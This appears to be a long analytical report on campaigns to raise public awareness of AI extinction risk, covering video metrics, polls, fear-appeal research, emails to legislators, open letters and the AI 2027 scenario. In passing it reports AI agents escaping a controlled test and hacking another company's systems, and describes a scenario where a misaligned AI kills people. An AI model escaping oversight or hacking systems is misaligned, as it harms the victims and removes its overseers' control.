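|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Total cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

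The makers give $0.39 per hour for MechaHitler, but $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. Their figure would match a total of about $163,000. The team guessed that each video took about 450 hours of staff time, having assumed that the second took as long as the first. Aric Floyd, the presenter, had earlier given Abramovitch and Austin a total of about $126,000 for AI 2027. The direct costs were almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the organisation values its employees' time.

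Each view lasted a little over nine minutes on average, much longer than a clip in a feed. The makers credit the first video's success to a story that kept people watching, a strong opening, an emotional ending, expensive-looking visuals and a charming presenter who understood the subject. They also kept changing titles and thumbnails and let YouTube test them against each other. They make dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. A newsletter to 500,000 people helped at the start.

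The team thinks MechaHitler did less well because people shared it less, its second half trailed off, and a channel's second video is less of a novelty. Other websites and apps accounted for 4 per cent of AI 2027's traffic and 1.1 per cent of MechaHitler's. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, urged his followers to watch MechaHitler twice, but the team saw no clear jump in views afterwards.

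These explanations are reasonable guesses from people who know the work well. But both videos had the same presenter and producer and a similar budget, and one still got more than three times as many views. Many other film-makers take care over their openings and get only a few thousand views. In this account, only the thumbnail tests compare alternatives directly, and they just show which picture people clicked on.

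The makers acknowledge that they know little about what happened after people watched. They estimate that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than website readers to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but most would never have found the website on their own. By this estimate, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between $0.34 and $34 for AI 2027 and between $1.25 and $125 for MechaHitler. The team says that even the high end compares well with some of the organisation's other programmes.

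An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 100 is compatible with almost any conclusion about value. The estimate also concerns 80,000 Hours' own goals, which include helping people into careers, so it may be a poor guide to awareness. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was trying to achieve, since view counts would be a suitable measure for raising awareness but not for prompting letters to politicians. The team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure. It has no good data on who watched or whether anyone behaved differently, so there is no measured change to compare with a control group.

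Another commenter objected that the AI 2027 video left out important caveats, especially how much the scenario depends on its authors' judgement. A viewer who remembers the video as an established forecast has become aware of AI risk but misunderstands how certain the scenario is. A short survey could have measured how many viewers made this mistake.

### Short clips and the feed

Michaël Trazzi has published retention figures for his most viewed TikTok, which had 1.4 million views and brought him about 11,000 followers. According to TikTok's statistics, 15.5 per cent of viewers, or about 217,000, watched all of it. If all the new followers finished the clip, 5 per cent of those who finished it followed him. Trazzi also says that retention was 18 per cent at the halfway point and 10 per cent at the end, which doesn't quite agree with the 15.5 per cent figure. On either figure, most viewers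 left before the halfway point, and most of those who remained watched to the end.

Six of his top ten clips ran for more than a minute, and four of those ran for more than two. Clips of 10 to 20 seconds got few views because, he says, TikTok's algorithm no longer promotes them.

Trazzi thinks the clips also work on viewers who did not follow him. In *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* (2025), he argues that a clip does not have to send people to a particular link, because TikTok shows viewers more of what they have watched, so they meet the subject repeatedly and from several angles. He adds that TikTok has 150 million active users in Britain and the United States, including many young people whom long YouTube videos do not reach.

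Recommendation systems respond to what people watch, so the argument is believable, but nobody has shown how strong the effect is for AI clips. Trazzi can see how many people followed him, but not what TikTok showed everyone else the next day. A researcher could test this by creating new accounts, watching an AI clip to the end on half of them, swiping past it on the other half, and comparing the feeds a week later.

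The effect he describes would also make later clips less effective at raising awareness. An algorithm that sends more AI clips to people who liked the first one sends fewer to people who didn't, so later clips increasingly reach people who have already heard of the problem. Those clips may deepen their concern, but they do little to bring in new people.

### Films and paid creators

Documentaries are known for changing public opinion largely because of a few famous examples. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators noted that animal welfare groups have made many documentaries, and that some funders want more, without clear evidence that films are a cost-effective way to help animals. The main recent documentary on AI risk is *The AI Doc*, which is about the threat from superhuman AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The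 trailer may have raised awareness more than the film did, since people can learn from the trailer alone that serious adults worry about this threat. But the view count doesn't show how many people saw the film or what they thought of it.

Paying creators is a more direct way to reach strangers. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Green's channel SciShow, which got 1.8 million views. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Groups in the movement have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

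A paid creator may not share the sponsor's fears. Green told the Inquirer that he wants to show his viewers a range of views on AI, and that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His sponsored video may therefore have introduced many people to the idea that AI could kill us without making them think it more likely, especially if they knew his opinion.

Recruiting creators can also bring in audiences that the movement has trouble reaching. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT on TikTok and took part in the Frame Fellowship, says her viewers are about 70 per cent women and include many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly discusses AI and work, so her viewers may become better informed about AI without hearing anything about extinction.

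YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a notice, so payment for a single video can be easy to see. A fellowship is harder to label because its conditions apply to a body of work. Frame required fellows to devote 60 per cent of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. A viewer who sees one clip cannot tell that this requirement exists. The Inquirer identifies Green's video as paid and his later interviews about AI as unsponsored, but it does not report what fellows told their audiences.

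Creators who take grants or fellowships would do well to tell their viewers, even where no rule requires it. They are valuable to a campaign because their audiences trust them, and viewers who later discover an undisclosed payment may discount both the creator and the warning. Opponents are already looking for such cases. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's hostility to AI. But a disclosure label may make some viewers dismiss a video immediately, and none of the groups has published a test of how much labels reduce persuasion.

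### Events and campaigns in 2026

Since December 2022, the Observatory has repeatedly asked people to name three causes of extinction. It counts them as aware if they name AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in December 2025. In 2026 it reached 34 per cent, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The first increase, from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent, was growth of 78 per cent, though the Observatory once reported it as 178 per cent.

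The question measures a mixture of whether people know the claim about AI and how likely they think it is compared with other threats. As a critic of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out, someone can know the claim and still think nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely. The Observatory would count that person as unaware. Barten answered that few people have three other extinction worries, and that asking for a percentage is worse because many people give a number even if they had never seen AI as a threat. His first study supports his second point, since participants put the chance at 13.5 per cent on average although only about 7 per cent of them had mentioned AI unprompted.

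The trend is more reliable than the level. With about 300 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance alone. However, the forecaster Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are more educated and more liberal than Americans overall, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. They may also have noticed the AI news of 2026 sooner than other people.

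That summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Pollsters then asked about AI repeatedly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) took its headline from a Politico survey of 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of respondents to that survey thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The Common Dreams headline presents these judgements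 of likelihood as fear.

Single polls like these record opinion at the height of the news, but pollsters have to repeat a question to find out whether opinion has changed. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a Reuters/Ipsos series on AI's effect on society, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a yearly Gallup comparison.

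| Question | Earlier | Later in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% | *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September) | The Straits Times |
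| Worker fears technology could make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (September) | Saad |

The idea that AI could cause human extinction seems to have spread much faster than the belief that AI is bad for one's own life. A summer of news about hacking agents, which few people had encountered themselves, could explain the difference. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could be due to chance in a sample of 1,277. Fear of losing work rose over a whole year, so the summer's news can't explain all of that rise.

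Two fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman's survey for the first time in 2026: 51.9 per cent of respondents feared harm to politics and 49.7 per cent feared harm to the economy. This may not be further evidence of a rise because, as Gazzetta mentions, the survey had not included questions specifically about AI before. The researchers did their fieldwork in April, before the summer's incidents, so the results will be a useful baseline if they ask the same questions in 2027.

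These events may have moved opinion more than campaigns did. Barten suspects that faster progress in AI and what he calls the "rogue AI summer" caused the latest rise, though he presents this as a personal impression. The difference in reach supports him. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, which would be around 180 million adults. AI 2027, the most successful campaign video described here, had 8.9 million views worldwide in its first months. The first jump in the Observatory's series also followed an event, the release of ChatGPT, when donors were funding very few videos.

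Campaigns may also have raised awareness. It rose by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, before the incidents, and donors began to fund many more creators during the last year of that period. In 2026 the campaigns and incidents overlapped, and their effects are difficult to separate even in principle. A researcher's resignation with a public warning is both an event and a piece of communication, and creators spent the summer explaining the hacking to their followers. None of the polls asked people where they had heard about the danger or what had changed their mind. Researchers could better distinguish the effects by surveying the same people every month and asking what they had watched and read.

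By late 2025 Otto had concluded from the Observatory's surveys that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. In Politico's poll the following September, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Whether such views affect a vote depends on their salience, where change is much harder to see. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked Americans in August 2026 to name the country's most important problem, they mostly named the economy or the government. Before the November midterm elections, voters put the economy, healthcare and the Iran war first, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

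## Asking people to act

Many more people agree with a campaign than do anything for it. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development, but most of them have probably never told a politician so. Someone who hears a warning about AI will write to a representative only if they accept that the problem is real, believe that writing would help, find it easy enough, and hear the request when they can act on it. If each of these four conditions ruled out half of the remaining audience, about 6 per cent would write.

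A warning mainly addresses the first obstacle. Research on frightening messages suggests that the second deserves at least as much care.

### Fear and efficacy

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. The message can also reassure people that the recommended act works (response efficacy), for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus, and that they are able to do it (self-efficacy).

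In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. People first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), they then try to control either the danger or their fear. If they see a workable step, they take it. Otherwise they avoid the subject, deny the risk or resent whoever raised it. ORAU's short summary of the theory, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, warns that a frightening message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

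The evidence supports a weaker version of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, to compare people who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening message moved people towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations.

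| Frightening message | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With either kind of reassurance | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without reassurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Frightening messages with reassurance had twice the effect of those without it, but both worked, and the researchers found no condition in which frightening people reliably made things worse. Some people may still react badly even when the average effect is positive. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Allen, found that frightening messages led to defensive avoidance as well as acceptance.

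The rows of the table compare different studies, so the reassuring messages may also have been better in other ways. Wong and Cappella avoided this problem by testing both kinds of message in a single experiment, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include. A frightening message without reassurance left people's intentions unchanged, while one with reassurance raised them by 0.81 standard deviations.

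High and moderate levels of fear had about the same effect in 21 samples from studies that tested at least three levels, although the estimate is imprecise. Messages that stressed only the severity of the outcome raised intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also told people they were personally at risk did change behaviour. Extinction is already as severe as an outcome can be, so a video about AI probably gains more from explaining why extinction could happen in the viewer's lifetime than from a more gruesome ending.

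*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) compared telling people that an act is effective (response efficacy) with telling them that they are able to do it (self-efficacy). Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, frightening messages worked better when they included response efficacy, while including self-efficacy made no detectable difference. In 19 comparisons where experimenters had varied the reassurance within frightening messages, response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two kinds together raised them by 0.81. The difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance.

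Only one of their 84 manuscripts tested self-efficacy separately, so its value remains uncertain. In that experiment, which was about exercise, the frightening message oddly worked best without reassurance, according to the figures in Tannenbaum and colleagues, but each comparison involved just 40 people. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, advises against relying on fear alone and says that training people in the skills they need will usually work better.

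These findings may not carry over well to AI. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people who follow the advice protect themselves, whereas an email to a senator protects nobody unless many other people write too. Environmental messages are a closer parallel, and their average effect on intentions and behaviour was close to zero (0.06, from 11 comparisons). Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, perhaps because they also counted attitudes. People may become more worried about a shared danger without doing anything about it.

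The theory also doesn't account for the possibility that people will try to control a danger in ways nobody recommended. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". A blog post doesn't establish a motive, and OpenAI has an interest in making that accusation. Even so, anyone who tells people they may die should probably also suggest something lawful and useful they can do.

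### Three kinds of request

The founder of Lens Academy, which offers an online course on AI safety, visited the creators' camp in Berkeley in 2026 and afterwards wrote some advice. A creator can ask viewers for nothing, ask them to take a specific action, or send them to a course.

| Request | What viewers hear | What the creator can count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Information only | Views, followers | Viewers may never act |
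| Direct | Sign, donate, write or march | Signatures, money, emails, attendance | Viewers may act once and forget |
| Referral | Visit a website or take a course | Clicks, sign-ups, completions | Several steps remain before anyone helps |

Creators who ask for nothing hope that viewers will later vote for a sympathetic candidate or join a protest. They also avoid irritating people who dislike being sold things. The fear research provides little evidence about this choice, because fear appeals include a recommendation by definition, so even the messages without reassurance usually gave people a step to take. Witte's model implies that people would be more avoidant after a video that frightens them and then ends, but the meta-analyses did not measure that case.

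Direct requests have become very easy to fulfil. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* is a web form that finds a user's representatives, asks which issues matter most to the user, drafts a message the user can edit, and sends it. The organisation also promises to follow up with ways to stay involved, so it can ask users to act again. This may matter because frightening messages are less effective at promoting repeated acts than single ones, and a mailing list lets the organisation request each act separately.

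Lens Academy's founder prefers that creators refer viewers to a course of about 25 hours, because the creator then only has to interest them enough to open a website. People who finish the course should also be more likely to keep signing and donating. This is plausible, and a course can teach skills in the way Albarracín recommends. But anyone who completes 25 hours of study was probably keen at the start, and the founder has an interest in recruiting students.

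A referral can start from a worry viewers already have. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Lens Academy's founder therefore suggests offering viewers who fear for their jobs a free half-hour lesson on which work AI will automate last. The lesson would teach how competition and automation work, then use the same ideas to explain how people could lose control of AI. Another suggestion is a two-minute quiz on spotting deepfakes that collects email addresses.

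This could bring in people who would never click on a video about extinction, but it could also make them feel tricked, particularly if the lesson rushes through the advice on jobs to reach the warning. A course provider can reduce that risk by saying at the start what the lesson covers and answering the original question properly.

Creators can combine the three approaches. The founder suggests making some videos only to build an audience and others to ask that audience to act, then judging the channel by its total clicks per month rather than judging each video separately. A creator who follows this advice too literally may replace a difficult, useful request with an easy one that gets more clicks, and the founder warns against this too.

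### Timing the request

A request at the start of a video reaches almost every viewer, but it comes before the argument for it. It may also drive viewers away, and the platform will then show the video to fewer people. A request at the end reaches people who know why the action matters, but few viewers are still watching by then.

Only about 15.5 per cent of viewers finished Trazzi's most viewed TikTok. A request in its last second would prompt as much action as one in its first only if those viewers were more than six times as likely to act as the average person who saw the opening. They might be, since someone who swipes away after three seconds is unlikely to write to a politician. The comparison also assumes that an opening request does not reduce views.

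AI in Context has ended its videos with a "What to do" section that refers viewers to links for 80,000 Hours, the course provider BlueDot Impact and ControlAI, although its makers have not yet settled on what they most want viewers to do. The average view of the AI 2027 video covered 29 per cent of it, so unless people skipped ahead, at most about 29 per cent of views can have reached the final section. The team could test other placements by publishing two cuts of its next video, with the request in different places and a separate link in each, and counting the visits to each link.

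The timing of a request also matters. In 2025 the Palestine Solidarity Campaign asked British councillors to sign a pledge through an online form, and 1,152 did so in about two months. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), the war in Gaza was in the news and elections were approaching. The campaign also had a network of activists built over 40 years, so timing was not the only reason for the response.

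### The Siliconversations and Rational Animations videos

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, by Trazzi, praises a Siliconversations video called *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick is to email a representative with ControlAI's tool. The video's title contains a threat, a promise that the act is easy and a claim that it works. It also filters the audience, because people who click on it already know that the video will suggest something to do.

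| | Siliconversations | Rational Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Views | At most 80,000 | 1.4 million |
| Emails | More than 2,000 | No count given |
| Emails per 100 views | At least 2.5 | Under 0.15, if there were fewer than 2,000 emails |

At the smaller video's rate of emails per view, the Rational Animations collaboration would have produced 35,000 emails. If Trazzi is right that it produced fewer emails than the smaller video, it produced less than a seventeenth as many per view. He credits the smaller video's success to its creator's persistence, which he contrasts with the common practice of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments.

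Other explanations are possible. Regular viewers of a small channel may trust its creator more than strangers trust a large one. They are also likely to be among the first to watch, so the rate might have fallen if Siliconversations had reached a million people. The 2.5 per cent figure is based on the number of emails, and some viewers may have sent more than one. Other creators may also not want to repeat the title's large claim that a 17-second email could stop AI from killing the viewer.

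A count for the larger video would show whether there is a gap to explain. ControlAI, which runs the tool, is best placed to provide one. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions the 17-second video among those made with ControlAI's partners, but it gives only view counts for the partnerships. Trazzi asked ControlAI to estimate how much traffic each collaboration had sent to its website.

As a counterexample, he writes that an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI. He gives no number, but if he is right, a long conversation can lead people to act even if it isn't built around a request.

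### What emails to legislators achieve

An email that takes 17 seconds to send may carry little weight with the person who receives it. Modern Action, which helps people contact their officials, reports that 92 per cent of congressional staff think individual messages influence undecided lawmakers, while a smaller majority, 56 per cent, think form letters do. These are staff members' opinions, and Modern Action has an interest in the results.

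Modern Action also cites a Yale field experiment in which legislators who learned what their districts thought changed their votes to match. The other legislators' votes were unrelated to their constituents' views. The experiment suggests that politicians may respond to public opinion when they know it. But an experienced legislator will know that a burst of emails from one YouTube channel's viewers is a much less reliable guide to a district than a survey.

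Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* summarises research in which legislators' offices gave priority to constituents, and many threw away messages from other people. A creator with viewers in 50 countries therefore needs a tool that matches each viewer with their own representative. The Center for AI Safety's form asks for a postcode or home address for this purpose. It is less clear whether staff would regard the form's tailored drafts as individual messages or as form letters with some variation. In the same research, rural legislators cared more about individual messages than urban ones did, and had a stronger preference for phone calls and visits. Republican and Democratic offices treated messages much alike.

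*Writing your representatives* tries to estimate how much one message changes the chance of a vote going the other way. To extend the estimate from a medium-sized state to Congress, its author scales the cost up by population, then doubles it because Congress probably receives more messages per person. The author invites readers to change these assumptions and warns them not to conclude that a campaign of several million messages could force a result.

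The most specific figures on AI come from ControlAI's campaign in Britain. The forum user lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign, partly with data from ControlAI's staff. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter of them are in the UK, and these British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, and lgonza credits the emails alone with about five to ten of those signatures.

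That works out at between 1,000 and 2,000 emails for each signatory. At the same rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have brought in one or two signatories. Private briefings brought in most signatories. About three advisers held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign beforehand signed after meeting them. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse, so the advisers would do worse with the rest.

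Each email takes only 17 seconds to send, so 10,000 emails take about 47 hours of the public's time in total. The emails look less effective than the briefings, but some may have persuaded a politician to accept a meeting, which would not be counted in the estimate as an effect of the emails.

In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched a larger letter-writing campaign, the Big Ask, for a British climate law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The letters seem to have helped, but more than 100 organisations had also joined the campaign, most people already accepted that climate change was real, and signing such a motion commits an MP to very little.

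Easy acts do not reliably lead to harder ones. Greenpeace UK collected 223,737 pledges from voters for a climate campaign that began in 2023, but the campaign sent candidates only 10,315 emails, fewer than five for every 100 pledges.

Emails to backbenchers also don't reach the ministers who make most AI policy. According to lgonza, official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show 314 meetings about AI at the technology department, almost nine-tenths of them with industry and none with ControlAI. ControlAI can still honestly tell its supporters that their emails have some effect. "Emails like yours have probably persuaded between five and ten politicians to sign" is less exciting than a trick that stops AI from killing you, but it also gives people the reassurance that made a difference in the meta-analysis, which is that emailing works.

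### Open letters

Signing an open letter takes even less effort than sending an email, but the signature can be news, depending on who signs. A journalist has much more reason to report that the head of an AI company is worried about AI than that one more member of the public is.

The 2023 extinction statement asked nothing specific of anyone, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and carry on building AI. Its clearest documented use came later, when other campaigns cited it as an authority. ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians opens by repeating the 2023 statement's central claim and attributing it to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began approaching politicians in December 2024, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

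ControlAI's 125 signatories include 93 members of the Commons and Lords and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. Two debates in the House of Lords followed. An amendment proposed in March 2026 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. A supporter of ControlAI drafted the amendment with the organisation's help, so its briefings and personal contacts may have mattered more than the list of signatories.

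In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger request, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of companies competing to build superintelligence could hardly have signed this statement and continued that work.

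A broad coalition usually needs broader wording. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters included Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The declaration's headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", which people can support without expecting AI to kill anyone. The newspaper adds that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, so citing the list as evidence of concern about extinction would misrepresent some of the people on it.

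An early signature from a well-known person can attract others. The People's Pledge, a British campaign for a referendum on EU membership, launched in March 2011, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. After about a year, 87 MPs supported it. But the public already favoured a referendum by a clear margin, so Johnson may have sped up a campaign that would have grown anyway.

### Results that take years

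Counting emails and signatures favours acts that people can finish in a minute. Marcus Abramovitch, defending his focus on viewing time, asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting less than a minute. He compared that with a ten-minute video, a 100-minute podcast and a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read. His point is that serious commitments follow long exposure. Trazzi partly concedes this and thinks ranking creators by emails alone would be short-sighted.

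Persuading a viewer to start a career in AI safety is worth far more than persuading one to send an email, but there is no agreed way to say how much more. Creators who count only emails give no value to the careers their videos inspire, while those who appeal to possible careers can justify any video, because it takes several years to find out whether viewers pursued them.

Lens Academy's founder suggests that creators send people to a good destination such as a course, count how many arrive, and leave the rest to whoever runs it. This makes the creator's job manageable, but the course's organizers still have to find out what students do afterwards. Counting clicks also misses people who hear a course mentioned and search for it a month later.

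Organisations that receive these people can supply some of the missing information. Robert Miles made a video about careers in AI safety with a link to 80,000 Hours' advice service, and Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours report whether traffic rose after the video's release. That would capture viewers who acted quickly. To identify those who apply two years later, 80,000 Hours would also have to ask on its application form what first interested them in the subject and which videos they had watched since.

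## Informing people who already follow the subject

People who already follow AI risk use what they read. A researcher checks a claim before relying on it, a policy adviser cites it in a briefing, and a forecaster changes one assumption and recalculates the result. Many others just send the link to a colleague.

Readers who want to check a claim need its sources and a clear account of which parts the author measured and which the author assumed. To cite it, they need a date, a stable link and a passage they can find again by searching. People who want to build on a forecast need its assumptions listed separately so they can replace any they doubt. People who pass a forecast on tend to copy a single sentence, so an author who wants them to include the uncertainty has to state it in that sentence. The original also needs a dated record of corrections, because an adviser may keep quoting a figure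 long after its author has stopped standing by it.

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described discussions with very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial", because only those audiences can hold MIRI to a high standard. It also considers them the people most likely to convince others.

### Papers, posts, newsletters, podcasts and reference sites

| Format | Main use | Where readers find the support | How corrections reach them |
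|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A result to cite | Methods, references, sometimes data | New version or published correction |
| Forum post | An early argument to test | Links, and objections in the comments | Edits and comments, on that copy only |
| Newsletter | News of what to read | Links to the originals | Next issue, or a note on the web copy |
| Technical podcast | The author's reasoning and doubts | Transcript and show notes, if there are any | Rarely |
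| Reference site | An explanation to look up or send | Links to longer texts | The page changes, sometimes without notice |

Papers are the easiest to cite, because each version stays fixed, but they can take months to appear. Forum posts come out sooner, and readers can dispute them the same day. One commenter on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of some AI forecasts, claimed a position between those of two of the forecasters. The commenter then rechecked the numbers and withdrew the claim, and later readers can see both comments.

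Newsletter writers work quickly and sometimes have to correct what they publish. In 2024 MIRI's newsletter reported, citing a Politico article, that some leading laboratories did not seem to be honouring their voluntary agreements. A note dated 15 May added that the writer was now highly uncertain whether the laboratories had made specific commitments at all. In July MIRI added another note to correct an issue that had presented a year-old interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky as new. Dated notes like these are good practice, but subscribers who had already read the email would not have seen them.

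A well-prepared interviewer on a technical podcast can ask authors about things they left out of the text. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Filan questioned Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, for more than two hours. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, AI kills nearly everyone. Lifland said he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans at less than 50 per cent, while many of his co-authors had been close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. He also said they had not thought much about why the AI waits two years before killing people. Both answers would help a researcher decide how far to trust the scenario.

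The interview has a transcript with headings and time stamps, so a reader can find those answers without listening to the recording. But people speaking from memory can be imprecise. Lifland said he had forgotten the figure they gave for the chance of the specific goals that the scenario gives its AI, then put it at "maybe 10% or 20%". Anyone citing the figure would need to look up the original.

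Reference sites serve people who want an answer to one question and people who want to send that answer to someone else. In *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, melissasamworth (2025) reported on behalf of AISafety.info that people who already accept the risk find explaining it to friends difficult, tiresome and easy to get wrong. The site's team wanted to give them a link to send instead, so the site has two audiences, a sender who cares about accuracy and a recipient who may know nothing about the subject.

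The team planned a 12-minute overview video for the home page and published the script before filming. It asked newcomers to complete a survey and invited knowledgeable readers to check the facts. This order was sensible because a script is easy to correct, and correcting a mistake after filming may mean filming again.

### Rock and wave content

MIRI expects its "rock" content to remain useful for several years, while its "wave" content responds to current events. MIRI decided to begin with rocks because it thought work on them would be most valuable over time. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. When forum user Roko asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that more effort was going into rock content.

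The online reference is the part of this plan for people already involved. A reader with an objection can go from the book to a longer answer there, so the book can stay short enough for everyone else to finish.

Rock content also goes out of date. A general argument about why an AI might resist correction may last for years, while a forecast on the same site may need revising within months. Wave content can become a source, because researchers search old forum threads and newsletters to find out who said what and when. Even a quick post should therefore have a date and a link to its evidence.

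### AI 2027 from text to clip

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on a website in April 2025, was an attempt to write rock content as a story. In the story, an American company automates its own research, China steals its AI, and the race between them speeds up. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

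A panel beside the text shows numerical forecasts for each stage of the story. Supplements cover computing power, when AI automates coding, the speed of progress after that, the AI's goals, and security, so someone who doubts one part of the story can look up the reasoning for it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed drafts. The nonprofit, which produced the scenario, also offered $100 for each error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

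The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the researchers' drafts, and they joke that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

The layout could still mislead careful readers, some of whom assumed that the calculations in the supplements had produced the story. Lifland told AXRP that this was true of the computing forecasts and largely true of the AI's goals. The forecasts of dates and speed came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, partly because moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. A note on this at the top of each supplement could have prevented the confusion.

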